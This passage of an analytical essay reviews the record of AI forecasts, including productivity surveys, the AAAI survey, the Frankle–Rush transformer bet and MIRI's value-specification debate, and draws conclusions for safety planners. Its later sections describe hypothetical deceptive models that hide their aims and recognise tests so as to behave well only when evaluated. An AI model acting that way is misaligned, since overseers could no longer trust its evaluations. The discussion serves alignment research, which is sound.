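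Several simpler methods give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most rely on METR's estimate, on Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI does, or on employees' reports of how much faster they work. The METR trial showed that such reports can be unreliable. In a survey published in May 2026 (METR 2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but put the gain in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

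The group's earlier scenario was good but predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that the scenario's measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. At 75%, a development predicted to take two years would take two years and eight months.

The new forecast is easier to score than most of those from 2005 to 2018 because it has a deadline and probabilities. But people could still disagree for some time about whether a superhuman researcher had arrived, since no company is likely to dismiss all its researchers to test the claim.

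### Whether current methods are enough

Many AI researchers doubt that current methods will lead to artificial general intelligence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. AAAI (2025) also reports that 61.8% of those who answered thought human-level reasoning would take at least 50% symbolic methods, meaning the explicit rules and logic that Lenat and Marcus favoured.

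Only slightly more than half of the 475 respondents answered questions on reasoning, so 61.8% is about 160 people. Two-thirds of all respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. University researchers have less reason than companies to promote large models, but they have less access to unreleased ones, and some have spent their careers on methods that large models displaced. The panel behind the report included Brooks and Etzioni, and Norvig contributed to its chapter on general intelligence.

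The 76% cannot be scored as it stands, because "current approaches" might or might not include models that write and run programs, and there is no agreed test for general intelligence. The question about symbolic methods is even harder to score, because it isn't clear what would count as 50% of a system.

A bet between two researchers is much better worded. Jonathan Frankle bet Sasha Rush that a "Transformer-like" model would still have the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. This is a route claim with a date, which is rare. In October 2025, 19 forecasters on Metaculus collectively gave Frankle's side 98%, on a question about the same claim that opened in May 2024. In April 2026, his side stood at 64% on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market.

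The two forecasts are far apart. If Frankle wins, they will have Brier scores of 0.0004 and 0.13, and if Rush wins, 0.96 and 0.41. Traders who had little money at stake may not have bothered to correct the price. They may also have worried about the word "Transformer-like", since some newer models replace part of the attention mechanism with something that needs less compute, and a judge has to decide how much a model can replace and still count.

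The outcome of the bet has little bearing on how dangerous AI will be, because a new design could replace the transformer at the top of the benchmarks and have exactly the same abilities. The outcome matters more to safety researchers, whose methods for looking inside a transformer might not work on its successor.

### From language to AI research

People who expect rapid progress often argue from the record on language. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this.

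1. Between 2005 and 2018, experts who said that learning from text could not reach some ability were mostly wrong.
2. They were wrong because they underestimated what one general method could do with more data and computing power.
3. The same method is now driving progress towards abilities such as automating AI research.
4. Experts who doubt it today have much the same reasons as the earlier doubters.
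5. So these abilities will probably arrive sooner than today's doubters expect, and without the extra ingredients they think necessary.

There is evidence for the opening premise, but it is weaker than the number of failed predictions suggests, because most of the failures come from the same surprise. The Forecasting Research Institute's results show how much this matters. In 2022, its experts expected faster AI progress than its superforecasters did, and gave the four benchmark outcomes probabilities 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as high. Multiplying these ratios as if the outcomes were independent gives about 65, which would move a reader from 3 to 1 in favour of the slower view to about 22 to 1 in favour of the faster one.

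That calculation assumes the four outcomes were independent, but better reasoning in language models lay behind all of them. If we count them as a single surprise of average size, the ratio is about 2.8, and the same reader ends up at roughly even odds. The right answer is between the two, probably nearer the lower figure. The record on language has the same problem, and its cases are older and less precisely worded.

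The claim about one general method is only partly true. Pretraining produced most of the progress in language, but today's models also needed attention, ratings from people, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Someone who said in 2015 that bigger networks would not be enough was right in a sense, though the missing pieces were further kinds of learning rather than hand-written rules. A doubter today could be right in the same way, but that will make little practical difference if researchers find the missing piece within a year or two.

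The method carries over better to some abilities than to others. Much AI research happens on computers, and a program can often check the results, as in mathematics, where progress was fastest. The choice of which experiment to run is harder to check. Laboratory biology depends on manual skill and equipment, and the trial with novices suggests that knowledge from text helps less there. Awareness of being tested is related to language, because a test usually differs from ordinary use in its wording or in how neatly everything fits together, and models learn from any such difference that helps them predict text. A claim that models will never notice they are being tested would be a barrier claim of the kind that failed before.

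Today's doubters sometimes repeat the earlier arguments. The chapter on robots in AAAI's report states that text lacks the "implicit mundane knowledge" that people take for granted, and that common sense "can only come from interaction" with the world. Levesque and his colleagues thought much the same about Winograd schemas before language models solved them. Other doubts are newer. The main one in the report's chapter on reasoning is that language models can't guarantee correct answers, which is still true.

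Measurement has improved since Lenat announced how much Cyc would know by 2007. Forecasters now often state probabilities, and benchmarks give them a trend to extend. This leaves fewer excuses for being wrong, but it also draws attention to whatever is easy to measure. A company can track its models' scores every week, but finding out whether AI speeds up research takes a long experiment that volunteers may refuse to join.

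Forecasters' incentives to predict early dates have changed less. Lenat had a project to promote, and today's company leaders have investors to impress, although their forecasts turned out only slightly too optimistic. Lifland and his colleagues want governments and companies to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI, and an early date strengthens their case. That is a reason to examine the inputs to their forecast before its conclusion, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong, since people who expect danger soon would naturally want a pause.

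The record supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the argument. When an expert says that a learned model cannot do a computer task with a checkable result, the record is a good reason to expect a counterexample soon. But it does not justify making every forecast date earlier. The failed date claims from 2005 to 2018 were all too early, while survey forecasts since 2016 have mostly been too late, so no single correction would have fixed both.

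Overcorrecting is a danger. A reader who concluded from the virology test that experts underestimate AI in biology, and so raised the forecast for the novices' trial, would have made a bad forecast worse. The 2016 survey's forecasts would also have scored worse if their dates had been much earlier.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on the risk of human extinction or similar catastrophes. So if someone was right about language models, we have some reason to trust their next forecast about abilities, but hardly any reason to trust their forecast of what those abilities will lead to.

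### Knowing what people want

One dispute about the record concerns alignment itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had argued for years that it would be very hard to get an advanced AI to act on human values. When GPT-4 followed instructions sensibly and gave reasonable answers to moral questions, some people thought MIRI should admit that the problem was easier than its researchers had claimed.

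Much of the dispute goes back to Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which imagines a machine that grants wishes by the most readily available means. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, so you wish for her to be far from it. The building explodes and throws her body a long way. If you add that she must be alive, she might survive with terrible injuries, and every further condition leaves something out. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless the machine shares all the values you would use to judge the result.

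Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) gives a deliberately rough version of the debate that followed GPT-4. Critics say that Yudkowsky's essay made common sense sound very hard to get into a machine, but that a language model asked to get someone's mother out of a fire would not suggest throwing her through a window. Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger reply that they always expected an advanced AI to understand human values, but doubted that it would care about them. Bensinger had already made this point in an essay titled "The genie knows, but doesn't care".

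Barnett's argument is more careful than the critics' version, and he added a note at the top asking readers not to read him as saying that MIRI thought AI would fail to understand values. He is writing about an intermediate step called value identification, which means obtaining something people can use to find out how good any outcome is. An AI that understands values does not automatically provide this, because it might lie or stay silent. Barnett thinks MIRI treated value identification as a large part of the difficulty, and that GPT-4 went a long way towards solving it, since anyone can describe an outcome to it and get a judgement about as sensible as an ordinary person's.

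If someone in 2007 had found a short computer program that rated outcomes as a decent person would, alignment researchers would have considered it a major discovery. They would have known what goal to give an AI, though they would still have had to build one that aimed for high ratings. GPT-4 contains something like that program, but it is spread over a huge number of parameters.

Yudkowsky later added a note to the 2007 essay, writing that it would "obviously be false" to say that he or MIRI had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. The essay is about the algorithmic complexity of values, which is the length of the shortest program that would capture them. He says this matters because it affects "the complexity of what you need to get an artificial superintelligence to want"; a more complex goal is harder to instill by accident.

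Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the essay itself. Its example has no AI in it, and its argument doesn't depend on the wishing machine being unable to understand people. Judged by its own wording, the essay contains no failed prediction about understanding. The record on language even supports the essay's argument, because Cyc's staff spent decades adding conditions of the kind the wisher needs and always found more to add.

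Barnett is right on the narrower point that something too complicated to write down can still be learned from text, as the same record shows. At least one person who shared MIRI's early view has acknowledged changing their mind about this. In 2007, they thought nobody could safely extract even approximate human values in a usable form. How much this helps with alignment is still an open question. One reply to Barnett was that choosing a good target was less than a fifth of the problem to begin with. Another was that a judge about as good as a person may not be good enough when a much more capable system searches for outcomes the judge rates highly, because the system may find cases where the judge is wrong.

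*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes a position between the two. It accepts that a system can know what "honesty" means without being motivated to be honest. But today's models learn such concepts very early, which makes it more likely that their motives will be built from them. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training with natural selection, which favoured people who had many descendants yet produced people who use contraception. The essay points out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not have made them want it directly. People who train AI can at least refer to honesty in terms the model already understands. This is a plausible reason for some optimism, though it does not show that the training works.

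### Why ability is poor evidence of aims

Forecasts about language were nearly all about abilities (what a system can do when it tries) rather than dispositions (what it tends to do, including when it thinks nobody will check). Finding one reliable way to bring out an ability is enough to show that a system has it.

The same tests reveal little about a model's dispositions. Suppose a model that aims to do what people want would answer 98% of a set of moral questions well. A model with other aims that can predict which answers people like would also get about 98%. The likelihood ratio is about 1, so a high score should barely change anyone's mind about which model they have. Better understanding makes the problem worse, because a model that understood people poorly might reveal its other aims in its answers.

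To learn about a model's dispositions, researchers need situations in which an honest model and a dishonest one would behave differently. For example, they could give a model a chance to cheat when it believes that nobody is watching. If a dishonest model would cheat in 30% of cases and an honest one in 1%, each instance of cheating is evidence of dishonesty with a likelihood ratio of 30. But a dishonest model that can recognise tests might behave well in all of them, and the results would then have a ratio close to 1. The ability to recognise tests therefore matters more to alignment than most abilities do, and a forecast that it will arrive late should not reassure anyone who has not checked whether models already have it.

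Machines that learned from text came to understand human intentions better than most experts expected. This removes the risk that a well-meaning system will misunderstand a request, but it isn't evidence about whether a system is well-meaning.

### What a planner should do differently

People in governments and companies who have to prepare for these abilities will meet all three kinds of claim and should use each kind differently.

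A planner should work out which decision a predicted date affects before arguing about the date. Suppose a safety measure takes a year to put in place, costs 1 unit, and prevents 10 units of harm if it is ready when a dangerous ability arrives. It is worth starting now if the chance that the ability arrives in about a year is above 10%. Lifland and his colleagues give a range of 35% to 65% for AI that outdoes top experts before 2028, and every figure in that range leads to the same decision. A critic who thinks they are exaggerating would have to argue for less than 10% to change it.

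If the measure costs 5 units, the threshold rises to 50% and the range matters a lot. Then it may be better to tie the decision to an event than to a year, for instance by agreeing in advance to bring the measure into force once tracking shows that systems have a certain ability. The method of tracking has to be unlikely to give a false result. Employees' reports of how much faster they work would be a poor choice, and a single benchmark might be too.

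Claims about which method will produce an ability deserve less attention than they usually get. A system that automates AI research will be able to do the same things whether it is a pure transformer or a hybrid with symbolic parts. Planners should mainly ask which safeguards depend on the method. If a monitoring technique works only on transformers, a change of design would make it useless, so someone should be working on an alternative even if the forecasters on Metaculus are right to give transformers 98%. The record also doesn't support waiting until a favoured ingredient appears. A government would be repeating the bet that Church lost if it took the 61.8% of respondents in AAAI's survey as a sign that human-level reasoning must wait for a return to symbolic methods.

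Barrier claims are the most dangerous to rely on, because people use them to justify doing nothing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of biology, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. Over ten years, those come to about 3% and 14%. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, so a planner who believed them would have scheduled countermeasures about five years too late. In another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the experts thought that protecting models against attempts to bypass their safeguards and requiring companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders would together cut the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%.

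The planner should not simply adopt the 1.5% either. After AI had matched the virologists, Parry and colleagues' 77 forecasters still put the annual risk of a major human-caused outbreak, defined slightly more broadly, at 0.3%. The estimate fell to 0.2% among those surveyed again after learning how little the models had helped the novices. The earlier experts may have imagined that an AI able to pass the test would be more useful in a laboratory than it was.

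When an expert says that AI cannot do something dangerous, the planner should ask which experiment could disprove the claim, and fund a repeat of it with each new generation of models. The novices' trial used models from mid-2025, so its result is weak evidence about models from late 2026. Its forecasters now expect a success rate of only 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. These cautious figures come from people who have just been surprised in one direction, and the expense of another trial is small compared with the harm of a surprise in the opposite direction.
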